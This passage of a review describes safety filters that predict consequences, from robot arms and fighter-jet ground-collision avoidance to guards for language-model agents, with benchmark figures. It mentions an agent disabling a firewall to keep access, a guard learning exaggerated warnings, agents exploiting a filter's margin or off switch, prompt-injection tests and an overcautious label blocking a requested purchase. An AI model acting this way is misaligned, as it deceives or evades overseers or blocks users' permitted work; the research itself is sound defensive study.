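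The researchers trained the agent to play the game with the filter in place and kept it on afterwards. In simulated matches, the agent won more often than agents trained with eight other safe-learning methods. On hardware, it feinted past a person to score and followed the person's changes of direction when defending. Agents trained by other methods left the field, ran into the person or fell.

Wu and colleagues also extend the theorem that perfect filtering does not limit the best achievable reward. They prove that if both players have perfect filters, no opponent who also acts safely can exploit an equilibrium strategy of the filtered game. Their result does not cover unsafe opponents or filters that make errors.

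### How much does an imagined future help?

A filter with a world model may succeed for reasons other than the world model, such as good training data or a cautious fallback policy. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates these influences better than most studies. Its robot arms use a *world-action model*, a neural network that proposes movements and can also generate video of their results. It proposes 16 commands at a time, about a second of motion. Before the robot moves, the model predicts the resulting images, and a small separate network uses them, the current camera views, the robot's state and the commands to score the risk.

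WAtcher's simulated video ends with the proposed commands, and no fixed policy takes over afterwards. If the scoring network rejects the commands, the robot retreats toward where its last accepted movement began, but the filter never simulates this retreat. WAtcher therefore checks whether a movement will soon cause harm, but not whether the robot could recover afterwards.

Shan and colleagues retrained the scoring network with different sources of future images to measure what the images contribute. They tested it on 1,600 movements that the robot's policy had proposed in simulation. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of hazards detected and the share of safe movements accepted, so guessing would score 50%.

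| Future images available to the scoring network | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, current views only | 80.2% |
| A future not tied to the exact movement proposed | 81.1% |
| A separately trained world model | 83.0% |
| The policy's own video model | 85.3% |
| A larger video model, about 22 times slower | 87.2% |
| The true simulator | 89.9% |

The imagined future gives just over half the improvement that perfect prediction would. The images have to show the result of the particular movement, since a general idea of what comes next adds less than a point (second row). Only 96 of the 1,600 movements were hazardous, so each additional hazard detected raises the score by about half a point. The errors that remain with the true simulator must come from the scoring network or its limited view, which is only the final image from each of three cameras.

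Better detection also led to fewer accidents in simulation. Hazardous events occurred in 108 of 400 trials without a filter, 65 with a version of the filter that didn't use future images, and 39 with the full filter. Both versions rejected about 7% of the proposed movements, so the difference came from which movements they rejected. The imagined images helped most with slips and falls, which occurred in 43 trials without the images and 25 with them. Unwanted contacts fell from 22 trials to 14. It is harder to tell from the commands alone whether an object will stay upright than whether there will be a collision.

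Replays of the 39 remaining cases show that the lack of a fixed policy may have contributed to some of the accidents. In 22 cases, the filter had accepted a movement that directly caused harm. In another 12, an earlier movement had created a situation that would lead to an accident unless the robot intervened, such as an object left about to tip over. These accidents still happened when the researchers made the robot hold still. An accurate and sufficiently long rollout with a no-op policy after the proposed movement would have revealed them. Two more accidents began during a retreat or an emergency stop, which the filter had not simulated either.

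The filter judged individual movements cautiously. Only 146 of its 666 rejections prevented a hazardous movement, but it also accepted 18% of the hazardous ones. Most rejections were false alarms because fewer than 2% of all proposed movements were hazardous. The false alarms did little harm in this setting, where the robot could back up and try again.

Shan and colleagues also asked ten general-purpose AI models to judge 300 movements from similar simulated tasks. The best scored 73.0%, compared with 94.2% for the small scoring network. Adding the imagined images raised the scores of the three strongest models by about 3 points. With further help, including the safety rules and a few examples, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra reached 81.0%. On tasks that the scoring network had not trained on, the gap was much smaller, 77.0% to 74.4%, so much of the network's lead seems to come from training on similar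 tasks.

One weakness is that the same video model helps propose the movements and predict their results. If the model cannot simulate a hazard, the robot may propose a dangerous movement and the filter may accept it. A separate world model would be more independent, but the one in this experiment was less accurate.

#### The test on a real arm

Shan and colleagues staged three dangerous situations for a UR7e robot arm: a bottle in its path, a cup near the edge of a table, and a movement aimed slightly too low. They used 20 arrangements of each. Two observers counted the accidents without knowing which filter was active.

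| Filter on the UR7e | Accidents in 60 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 43 |
| Collision check from a depth camera | 19 |
| Scoring network without imagined images | 13 |
| Scoring network with imagined images | 6 |

The full filter also raised the number of completed tasks in these situations from 18 to 44. It gave three false alarms in 60 control runs without a hazard. It made little difference on the arm's ordinary tasks, where the arm succeeded in 148 of 200 trials with the filter and 151 without it.

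Most of the reduction in accidents came from the scoring network alone, which prevented 30 of the 43 accidents without using generated images of the future. Adding the images prevented 7 more, which is encouraging given their poor quality. On recordings from the real robot, the images became blurry after about 0.3 seconds, but the filter relied on an image more than a second ahead.

### What hardware reveals and what counts as failure

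The UR7e experiment also measured how well safety training carries over from simulation to reality. In the same 60 arrangements, the arm still had 25 accidents with a scoring network trained only in simulation, 23 with one trained only on 258 short recordings from the real arm, and 6 with the network trained on both. A test in simulation could not have revealed the first network's drop in performance on the real arm, because the cameras, motors and objects would have been the same as in training.

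Experiments on hardware also test whether all the parts work together fast enough. Checking a movement added 32 milliseconds to each of WAtcher's decisions, which otherwise took 92 milliseconds. The walking robots had to finish simulating a full contest soon enough to respond to a pull. When the simulation took longer than one control step, the gameplay filter made a single decision for several steps.

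In each test, however, the filter had to prevent only a short list of failures. The S40 failed only if something other than its feet touched the ground, so it could have stepped on someone's foot or walked into a wall without failing. For the Franka arm, failure meant that candy left the bag. For the UR7e, it meant that a bottle toppled, a cup fell off the table, or contact with the table exceeded 15 N. Even in the game against a person, a collision counted against whichever player was approaching faster, so the robot could be in a collision without failing.

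The researchers also knew in advance which accidents they would stage. The main exception is the uneven ground, which was not in the gameplay filter's simulator, but it could still cause only the kind of failure that the filter had been trained to prevent. None of these experiments measured whether a robot that avoided its listed failures caused other kinds of damage.

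## Aircraft in service that simulate an automatic recovery

The robot experiments lasted a few dozen runs and used staged accidents, but fighter jets have carried a filter of the same general kind since 2014, including in real emergencies. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over a jet that is about to fly into the ground. The agent is a human pilot, and the fallback policy is a single maneuver in which the jet rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up hard.

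In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that his F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that the student regained consciousness during the maneuver and pulled harder himself.

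### Simulating the pull-up

The jet's computers simulate the recovery continuously during flight. Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a set of slides by NASA's manager for the flight tests, divides the rollout into three phases:

1. For a short delay, the jet continues its present motion.
2. A model of the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
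3. The jet climbs away in a straight line.

The world model accounts for the jet's mass, configuration and available thrust. The software then scans a stored map of ground heights, groups the points into distance bands, and keeps only the highest point in each band. This simplification is cautious because it treats a peak at the edge of the scanned area as if it were directly in the jet's path.

If the simulated path comes too close to this terrain profile, the autopilot flies the maneuver. It returns control to the pilot once the jet is on a course that clears the ground.

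A jet can't stop in the air, so the rollout ends in a climb. This gives a weaker assurance than ending with a parked car, because a climbing jet with an unconscious pilot may dive again, and the system would then have to repeat the recovery.

### Why preventing collisions comes third

The developers ranked their requirements. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the Air Force's magazine, gives the definitions:

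1. *Do no harm*: the system must not make the jet lose control, exceed the limits of the jet or the pilot, or put either in danger.
2. *Do not interfere*: pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation undisturbed.
3. *Prevent collisions*: the system must maneuver the jet away from the ground.

Auto GCAS puts more weight on avoiding false alarms than on catching every danger. Under Skoog's criteria, it may act only with "reasonable certainty" that the maneuver won't make things worse. In theory, a veto has the opposite priority, since it may raise false alarms but must never miss a danger.

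Hobbs and colleagues give an example of how an automatic recovery could cause a crash. If the navigation unit fails and reports the wrong orientation, the "recovery" might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore stays inactive when a subsystem it depends on has failed. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refueling, and when the jet is flying too slowly for the maneuver. The pilot has no automatic protection at those times, so the induction proof for vetoes doesn't apply to the whole flight.

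The second requirement outranks the third because, as an introduction by the FAA VAIL Project explains, pilots switch off an automatic system that keeps interfering, and it then protects nobody. Unnecessary pull-ups can also distract or disorient pilots.

### Waiting until the last moment

To find out how late the system should act, researchers in a 1995 study had pilots fly toward the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles. Each pilot started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort, then rated its timing and the anxiety it caused. The developers used these ratings to set a limit, under which an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the point where starting a recovery would leave the jet just scraping the ground.

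Earlier efforts had used height above the ground as the trigger, which works badly because the height a jet needs to recover depends on its dive. A jet in a 30° dive at a constant 200 m/s loses 100 m during a one-second roll and about another 130 m during a 5-g pull. The recovery must start above 230 m to succeed and below 380 m to avoid being a nuisance. In a 60° dive at the same speed, the two heights are about 650 m and 910 m. A fixed trigger at 600 m would be too early in the first dive and too late in the second.

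Pilots can also choose a mode for very low flying that has smaller safety buffers and gives less protection. Two arrow-shaped marks on the display in front of them move toward each other as a takeover approaches, so it doesn't surprise them.

In the flight tests, crews aimed the jet at a peak near Edwards Air Force Base in California. According to Skoog's test plan, they began with at least 4 seconds to spare and worked down toward 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if they became uncomfortable. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base reported that on the last flight, an engineer aboard saw the jet kick up dirt from the desert floor without setting off the system.

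The official estimate of protection is lower than that test record might suggest. Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of crashes of this type, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Even if every recovery succeeds once it starts, the system can't prevent an accident in which it doesn't start one. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, describe the 98% figure as a design goal based on past accidents, so it is not a success rate measured in service.

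Lyons and colleagues also interviewed 15 test pilots, whose trust depended above all on the lack of false alarms. Using the maneuver pilots learn in training helped too. The interviews are good evidence of what makes such a filter acceptable but weaker evidence of how well ordinary squadrons accept it, because the test pilots had seen the system work many times and Skoog was one of the study's authors.

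### The record since 2014

The Air Force began fitting the automatic ground collision avoidance system to F-16s in the fall of 2014, and more than 600 had it by 2016. The F-35 followed in 2019. In 2022, all active F-22s, nearly all of the Air Force's F-35As and about two-thirds of its F-16s had a version of the system, according to Air Force Safety Center figures in Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the F-16 system in the spring of 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

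The system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the latest count, which the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave in December 2026 when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get it (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). That is about one save a year. Lockheed Martin has an interest in a high number, but Air Force sources describe several of the cases in detail. Two F-16 pilots blacked out over Nevada in January and July 2020. Both woke during the pull-up and helped with it, but the Air Force Safety Center concluded that their own actions would have come too late, according to Futurism.

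Each save is itself a counterfactual judgment, because someone has to decide that the jet would otherwise have crashed. Popular Science describes three F-22 incidents on which the official bodies disagreed:

| F-22 incident | What happened | Air Force Safety Center | Lockheed Martin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Mexico, 2016 | A warning sounded at 1,540 feet, and the disoriented pilot recovered unaided | Save | Not confirmed |
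| Alaska, 2020 | The system took over from a disoriented pilot in an inverted, descending jet | Save | Save |
| Pacific, 2021 | The system took over at 4,520 feet while the pilot was looking for another aircraft | Save | Not confirmed |

Lockheed Martin said it followed an internal analysis by a Department of Defense safety office. The first incident is poor evidence for automatic recovery because the pilot flew the recovery. The F-22 also uses a simpler version of the system, which replaces the terrain map with a minimum altitude that the pilot sets. Its record is therefore weaker evidence about how well comparing a simulated path with real ground works.

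The F-16 numbers are plausible given the earlier accident rate. According to Air Force statistics cited by Lockheed Martin, crashes of undamaged jets into the ground had accounted for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Based on past accidents, the Air Force predicted that the system would save 10 lives and possibly 14 or more aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life. The count of saves has already passed 10 and is close to 14.

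This is still no substitute for a control group. The program once stalled because of a similar weakness in the data. Shapiro writes that Pete Mapes, an Air Force physician and pilot, reviewed the accident study behind the delay in 2003 and found that it didn't account for flying hours. When he added them, the case for the system became clear. The public count of saves also omits the hours flown with the system on, as well as unnecessary recoveries and any crashes of jets that carried it.

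### Crashes it did not prevent

In October 2024 an EA-18G, a Navy electronic-warfare jet without Auto GCAS, flew into terrain near Mount Rainier in Washington State, killing both people aboard. Aviation Week quotes Navy budget documents saying that the system could have prevented several fatal crashes of the F/A-18 family over two decades.

The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) notes that the Navy's Super Hornets already had software that warns the pilot about terrain. A warning is useless to an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented one may respond with the wrong maneuver. The Navy's experience suggests that taking control helps more than a warning alone, although its aircraft and missions differ too much from the Air Force's for a fair comparison.

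Marine aviators pushed for automatic recovery on their older F/A-18s after seeing it save F-16 pilots, according to Naval Aviation News (2026), and the Marine Corps planned to field a similar system from early 2026. The aviators' request is probably better evidence than the interviews that pilots accept a filter that can override them. The Navy will begin installing Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and EA-18Gs, according to Aviation Week.

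The system is meant to keep a working jet from being flown into the ground, so it doesn't address some other kinds of crashes. An F-16 crashed in South Korea in 2023 after partially losing power (Cohen, 2024, *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*). Another crashed in Michigan in September 2026 after what may have been a bird strike, and the pilot ejected (Greet, 2026, *F-16 Crashes in Northern Michigan, Pilot in Stable Condition After Ejecting*). An automatic pull-up can't repair a damaged jet, and the simulation behind it assumes that the engine and controls respond normally.

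### From pilots to other agents

Auto GCAS works under conditions that favor a veto. Engineers know very well how an F-16 responds to its controls, and they checked the simulation against real flights. The terrain is mapped and doesn't move. A diving jet can also nearly always escape upward, since the sky above it is usually empty. Collisions between aircraft need a separate system, for which the developers considered nine maneuvers instead of one.

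The failure set also includes only collisions with the ground, so the filter would not intervene if a pilot bombed the wrong village from a safe altitude. The aircraft's service record supports simulating a recovery from one well-understood danger, but it does not show whether anyone could list the dangers for an agent with a wider range of actions.

Pilots do not normally try to defeat the system, but Lyons and colleagues worry that some may rely on it too much. Pilots who believe it will always step in might fly more aggressively, or use the marks on the display to judge how low they can fly. Some saves could then come from dives the pilots would never have risked without the system, so the number of saves would overstate its benefit.

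An agent trained for high reward might learn the same habit more thoroughly. It could use all the room up to the 1.5-second limit and spend much of its time at that limit, where a small error in the map or the model matters most.

The pilot can also interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped pilots trust the system, and giving them one makes sense because they want to survive the flight. If an AI agent had the same switch, the filter would protect against the agent's mistakes but not against deliberate harm.

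## Trials with language-model agents

An agent built on a language model is much harder to simulate than a fighter jet. Its actions are clicks, sentences and *tool calls*, which are commands that make other software do something, and nobody can write equations for how a website or a customer will respond. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about software and everyday life, so a designer can use one as the world model. Given a description of the screen and a proposed click, it predicts what would happen next.

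When a language model simulates an agent's action, it predicts the outcome in words rather than as a measurement such as distance or speed. A prediction like "The payment page opens" doesn't show how close the outcome is to failure, so a language model usually also has to judge whether it is acceptable. Long rollouts are difficult too, because each description builds on the errors in the one before. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) avoid them in *SafePred* for this reason.

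It is also unclear what the fixed policy should be. Stopping is fine for an agent that is about to send an email, but a household robot that stops may leave the stove on. Most designers leave out the fixed policy and predict only the action's consequences. Of the seven systems described here, only ReGuard has a fallback policy that takes over.

### A fallback policy learned from outcomes

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) present ReGuard in *From Refusal to Recovery*. Two of these colleagues, Bajcsy and Fisac, had earlier proposed such filters for chatbots, using the example of the child and the metal bowl. The paper starts from the premise that an AI system can cause an accident by refusing to act.

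The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning in a simulator. A language model ordinarily gives every possible next word a score for how likely it is. The training turns these scores into safety values, which estimate the smallest margin to failure still to come:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) · ℓ + γ · min [ ℓ, max Q(z′, a′) ]

Here z is the text the model has received, a is its answer, and ℓ is the margin to failure right after the action. The maximum covers the possible answers a′ to the next text, z′, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Suppose a car is 2 m clear of an obstacle after a turn, but the best next turn has a value of −1. Then Q = 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.97, and the filter rejects the first turn before any failure has occurred.

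The fallback policy uses the same scores and picks the answer with the highest value. A fixed policy therefore takes over after the proposed action, but only implicitly, because the model learns from simulated recovery attempts during training and the filter uses the learned value at run time without a rollout.

#### Driving by text

In the main test, a car moved at constant speed and could only steer. Every half second, the model received a written list of the distances and angles to two obstacles and the edges of the road, and chose left, straight or right. The researchers first let ReGuard steer at every step, with no other agent to protect. For this task they added a term for reaching the goal, so ReGuard learned to finish the course as well as avoid crashes.

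| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller that knows the exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Short-sighted training, realistic version | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The short-sighted driver started from the same small model but learned from verdicts on single answers. In the realistic version, another language model judged whether each turn would keep the car safe. The same training method reached 81.9% when the verdicts came from the controller, which had the exact positions. Learning from single answers can therefore work if the judge already has information about the consequences, which the language-model judge lacked.

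As a monitor, ReGuard overestimated its fallback policy's ability to recover. It accepted 99% of the actions from which the policy went on to recover, but also 44% of those from which the policy failed. Oh and colleagues found a similar weakness in a learned safety value on their simulated car, and simulating the fallback policy instead removed the weakness. The same remedy might work for ReGuard in a driving simulator, but on a website it would need a world model good enough to simulate the whole recovery.

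#### Why stopping added no successes

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter for three open models of different sizes. It took over only when its monitor predicted a failure, and it raised the success rate more than any other guard they tried. They also retrained a guard modeled on LlamaGuard, a widely used content classifier, on 200,000 driving examples to recognize actions that would cause an immediate crash. Agents with this guard had the lowest failure rate, but they reached the goal no more often than without it.

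This is because the guard could only end the run. Suppose an agent reaches the goal in 25 of 100 runs and crashes in the other 75. A perfect guard that can only stop the agent turns the 75 crashes into unfinished runs and leaves the 25 successes unchanged. Even the low failure rate is partly an artifact, since the simulation ended as soon as the guard intervened, whereas a real car would keep moving if its driver stopped giving commands.

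Adding a recovery policy to this guard helped little, because its warnings came too late. In the written driving task, the car travels about 5 m between decisions and has a turning radius of 12 m, so one decision can move it only about 1 m sideways. By the time a crash is one step away, steering usually can't prevent it. ReGuard's monitor and fallback policy were trained together, so the monitor tends to intervene early enough for the fallback to work.

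#### Shopping carts and spoken advice

In the second task, an agent had to get a shopping cart below a budget of $50 and could remove at most five items before checkout. Doing nothing leads to failure, as it does in the car. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, compared with five for the small model it was built from. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training. Pandya and colleagues suggest that large models may already have learned enough about shopping from the web. Eight carts are too few to show whether ReGuard or GPT-4o is better at the task.

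In the third task, ReGuard gave advice in full sentences to a driver that was another language model. One version of the driver followed advice only if it sounded urgent. With that version, ReGuard raised the success rate from 26.4% to 41.6%, partly by stressing the danger and writing the recommended action in capital letters. The researchers had put the correct direction into ReGuard's prompt, so the task tested persuasion rather than foresight. The training rewarded safe outcomes but not honesty, so an exaggerated warning that worked would have scored as well as an accurate one.

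Most of the general-purpose models in these comparisons date from 2024, and all are several generations old by late 2026, so ReGuard's lead over them is weak evidence of how it would compare with current models. Its lead over the short-sighted driver is more informative, because both started from the same model and differed mainly in what they learned from.

The method also needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many kinds of agent lack one. Training took 66 hours for the driving task and 150 hours for the carts, each on a single graphics card, and a new definition of failure would require new training.

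### Written forecasts and new plans

SafePred protects agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one example from the paper, an agent gets a project running by upgrading the computer's main copy of the programming language Python, but the upgrade breaks other software that relied on the old version. A filter that looked only at the upgrade would probably approve it.

A language model first turns safety documents into a list of rules. Each proposed action then goes through four steps:

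1. The language model receives the task, the rules, the agent's plan, a text version of the screen, up to seven recent steps and the proposed action.
2. It describes how the screen would change, and separately whether the action would help the task, block it later or do something irreversible.
3. It lists the rules that the action would break, which determine a risk score.
4. If the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes something else.

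In this forecast, no policy acts after the proposed step. The language model judges where things are heading in the long term without simulating the steps in between.

Chen and colleagues compared SafePred with HarmonyGuard on two benchmarks. HarmonyGuard also gives the agent feedback but judges only the current action. GPT-4o was the agent, and both filters ran on Qwen3-Max. The first benchmark, OS-Harm, consists of desktop tasks, some with attacks and some in which the agent may do harm through its own mistakes. The second, WASP, tests *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page.

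| Filter | OS-Harm: rules kept | OS-Harm: tasks completed | WASP: rules kept | WASP: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred's gains are large, but few of them came on tasks involving the delayed damage it was designed to prevent. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks, such as storing a password in readable form. The agent kept the rules in 41 of these without a filter and in all 44 with SafePred. Chen and colleagues report a completion rate of 35% for these tasks, but this repeats the figure for the whole benchmark. Their other results imply 25%, or 11 tasks, compared with 10 without a filter. On the 56 short-term tasks, completions doubled from 12 to 24.

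When the researchers removed the long-term forecast, the results on the 44 tasks fell back to those of the unfiltered agent. The forecast therefore seems to have worked, but the benchmark tested it very little. Chen and colleagues themselves complain that existing benchmarks contain few delayed or cumulative harms.

SafePred nearly doubled the tokens (the word fragments that language models process) used per task and made tasks take about three times as long. With a smaller version of SafePred, based on an 8-billion-parameter model, the agent followed the rules in 94% of OS-Harm tasks but completed only 23%, barely more than it did alone. That version was trained on examples generated on OS-Harm, so it may score lower on unfamiliar tasks.

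### A faster forecast without words

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written forecast with a numerical one. A language model with fixed weights converts the task, the observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A small recurrent network, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the run, then predicts the state one step ahead. This resembles the latent world models of the robot experiments, except that the input is text.

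From the predicted state, the filter calculates one score for immediate damage and another for risk that is building up. In training, the target for the second score is 1 at the step that does the damage, and 1, 0.51 and 0.26 at the three steps before it, counting backward. The filter combines both scores with recent averages of the second, so several slightly suspicious steps in a row can trigger an alarm.

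DreamGuard also has no fixed policy that takes over. The second score reflects what agents in the recorded runs did next. An early alarm may therefore stop an action that would have been harmless if the agent had chosen differently afterwards. DreamGuard also cannot suggest a replacement action.

DreamGuard's main advantage is speed. It averages about 25 milliseconds per action, while SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds in the same tests. On the test set of SafetyDrift, the benchmark it had trained on, DreamGuard caught 96.3% of dangerous runs and raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe ones. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 27 dangerous and 27 safe runs. On three other benchmarks, it caught 74 to 77% of dangerous runs, with false alarms in 10 to 29% of safe ones. On one of these, AgentDojo, two guards that make no forecast had a better balance between missed dangers and false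 alarms.

Lin and colleagues also ran a live test in which GPT-5.1 used mock tools in 48 dangerous and 52 harmless cases.

| Filter | Dangerous cases handled safely | Harmless cases completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 48 | 49 of 52 |
| SafePred | 20 of 48 | 35 of 52 |
| TS-Guard | 32 of 48 | 47 of 52 |
| DreamGuard | 35 of 48 | 47 of 52 |

DreamGuard did best, but it beat TS-Guard, which checks each action without predicting its consequences, by only three cases. In a further test that isolates the effect of prediction better, looking one step ahead mainly helped DreamGuard recognize safe actions. When it scored the current state instead of the predicted one, it still caught 76.1% of dangerous runs on the ASSE-Security benchmark, compared with 77.2%, but false alarms rose from 9.8% to 25.4%.

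### Other ways to look ahead

#### Hiding dangerous tools

*SafeMCP* works on the server that offers tools to an agent, and is named after the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) train a language model to predict the state a tool call would produce and then identify the tools that could do irreversible harm from that state. The server removes those tools from the list it next offers the agent. If the predicted state is unsafe, the server blocks the call. In one example, an agent with administrator rights might switch off a firewall to keep its access. If the server hides the tool for doing this, the agent opens only the port it needs.

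Wang and colleagues define a state as unsafe if every available action leads to failure, which matches the states outside the safe set. In practice, SafeMCP classifies states without simulating a fallback policy. It checks for the worst thing the agent could do next, whereas a veto with a fallback policy checks whether a particular recovery would work.

On ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools, SafeMCP raised GPT-4o's safety rate from 42% to 99%, while the share of tasks with useful results fell from 25% to 22%. Hiding tools can also help with the task. On the researchers' own benchmark of agents that seek extra powers, GPT-4o-mini's share of tasks with useful results rose from 17% to 35%.

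The second check also means SafeMCP can still block a harmful action after its world model makes a wrong prediction. In one case, the model did not predict that a search for a guest would return an ambiguous result. SafeMCP still blocked the next action, an email that would have sent the guest's access history to the wrong person.

#### Forecasting the agent's own behavior

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard, Vanguard, that summarizes what the agent itself will probably do in the rest of the run, instead of replacing the agent with a fixed policy. Vanguard then judges whether the run is safe. Training rewards a summary both for matching what happened and for leading to the right verdict.

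Vanguard's training data includes many runs that went wrong, so its forecasts can include bad behavior. They could still be wrong about an agent that behaves unlike those in the training data.

Vanguard reduced the rate of successful attacks on all four benchmarks in the paper. The rate fell most on LPS-Bench, a test of long plans by computer-using agents, where it dropped from 84.2% to 7.5%. On AgentDojo, it fell from 16.6% to 5.4%, and the agent completed 68% of harmless tasks with or without Vanguard.

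#### Predicting the next phone screen

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) protects agents that operate a mobile phone. It first screens the user's request for obvious malice. Before each tap, it predicts the next screen, describes it in words, and labels the result safe or unsafe. It looks only one step ahead. Because it has no fallback policy, an unsafe label ends the task.

On MobileSafetyBench, SeerGuard raised one agent's combined score for safety and usefulness from 0.191 to 0.596. But an example from its training data suggests it might be too strict. The task is to buy a white T-shirt on Amazon, yet clicking the checkout button is labeled unsafe because it leads to an unauthorized payment. A filter that learned to follow this label would stop the agent from completing the purchase the user asked for.

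#### Counting what usually happens

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared as Pro2Guard, uses a table of probabilities as its world model. It reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, then counts how often recorded runs moved from one combination of facts to another. In the paper's household example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 recorded transitions from one such combination, which gives a probability of about 17%.

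The filter uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the run will stay safe. Suppose an agent has left the kitchen with the stove on. At each step there is a 30% chance that it returns and a 2% chance that a fire starts, and otherwise nothing changes. The chance of a fire before it returns is 0.02 ÷ 0.32, or about 6%. If the designer requires a 95% chance of staying safe, the filter intervenes.

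In the household tests, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behavior by 65% and preserved 80% of completed tasks. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behavior by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. In driving tests, a threshold that produced no false alarms gave warnings up to 15.8 seconds before a violation, though typical warnings came later. The forecast covers the agent's usual behavior, so a new model or new instructions could make the table outdated.

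### Comparing the seven systems

| System | What follows the proposed action in the forecast | Response to danger |
|---|---|---|
| ReGuard | The fallback policy, through a learned value | The fallback policy takes over |
| SafePred | A judgment of long-term effects | The agent gets advice and replans |
| DreamGuard | One predicted step, with risk learned from recorded runs | The filter interrupts the action |
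| SafeMCP | One predicted step and the harm that tools could do next | The server hides tools or blocks the call |
| Vanguard | The agent's own likely behavior, in summary | The guard blocks the action |
| SeerGuard | The next screen only | The filter refuses the task |
| ProbGuard | The agent's usual behavior | The agent reconsiders or halts |

These systems' scores are hard to compare because the researchers measured different things. ReGuard's driving test counted crashes in a simulator. The tests of SafePred and SafeMCP mostly used language models to judge whether an agent had behaved safely. Wang and colleagues checked their judge on ToolEmu and found that it agreed with human reviewers on safety in 98% of cases and on usefulness in 88%.

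Some tests also used recordings, while others let the agent continue. On ToolEmu, SafeMCP ran live, but most of the guards it was compared with judged recorded runs. Using recordings is reasonable for a guard that can only stop the agent, since the run would have been the same up to that point. However, the agents using SafeMCP got new attempts at the tasks, while most of the others did not.

SafePred's results vary the most between tests. In its own paper, agents using it followed the rules in at least 97.6% of tasks on both benchmarks. When Lin and colleagues ran it on their four benchmarks, it flagged only 15 to 38% of the dangerous runs. Their main tests used recordings, in which advice can't change what the agent does next, and this explains part of the difference. The original tests also gave SafePred rules taken from the papers that introduced each benchmark, so its rules roughly matched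 what the evaluators would count as a violation. Neither point fully explains its weak result in the live test, where the agent also completed far fewer harmless tasks.

A high score doesn't show which part of a filter produced it. Chen and colleagues tested how accurately several filters labelled individual steps in recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred labelled 90.6% of steps correctly, HarmonyGuard 89.5%, and a general safety classifier that makes no forecasts 89.4%. The general classifier also raised fewer false alarms than SafePred. Yet the WASP task completion rate was 21 percentage points higher for agents with SafePred than for those with HarmonyGuard. Better advice and replanning seem more likely to explain this gap than better detection of danger.

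A filter can also achieve a low attack success rate by blocking too much. For three of Vanguard's four benchmarks, Xiong and colleagues report only how often attacks succeeded. A guard that stopped every run would score zero on that measure, the best possible result. On the fourth benchmark, AgentDojo, they also measured useful work.

In tests of Vanguard's parts, averaged over three benchmarks, attacks succeeded 7.2% of the time with the full guard, 12.3% when it gave its verdict without first writing a forecast, and 5.2% when it received a summary of what really happened next. Accurate information about the future therefore helped. But a guard whose forecasts were rewarded during training only for matching what really happened allowed 14.5% of attacks, almost as many as the 14.9% for one that had never learned to forecast. Writing a forecast might also help by making the model state its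 concerns before it decides, even if the predicted events are wrong.

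## Whether the predictions are what makes language-model agents safer

To measure how much the forecast itself contributes to a filter's results, researchers have to change the forecast, or how the agent receives it, and keep everything else the same. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of change in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*.

### Advice and vetoes

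Zhao and colleagues did not test SafePred or its rivals directly. They built simplified versions of the two arrangements that such systems use, and compared them with an agent that received no forecasts:

- *Advice only*: the agent may ask a language model what a proposed action would lead to, and then decides for itself.
- *Veto*: a program blocks actions whose forecast looks too risky and, as in SafePred, sends the agent an explanation so that it can propose something else.

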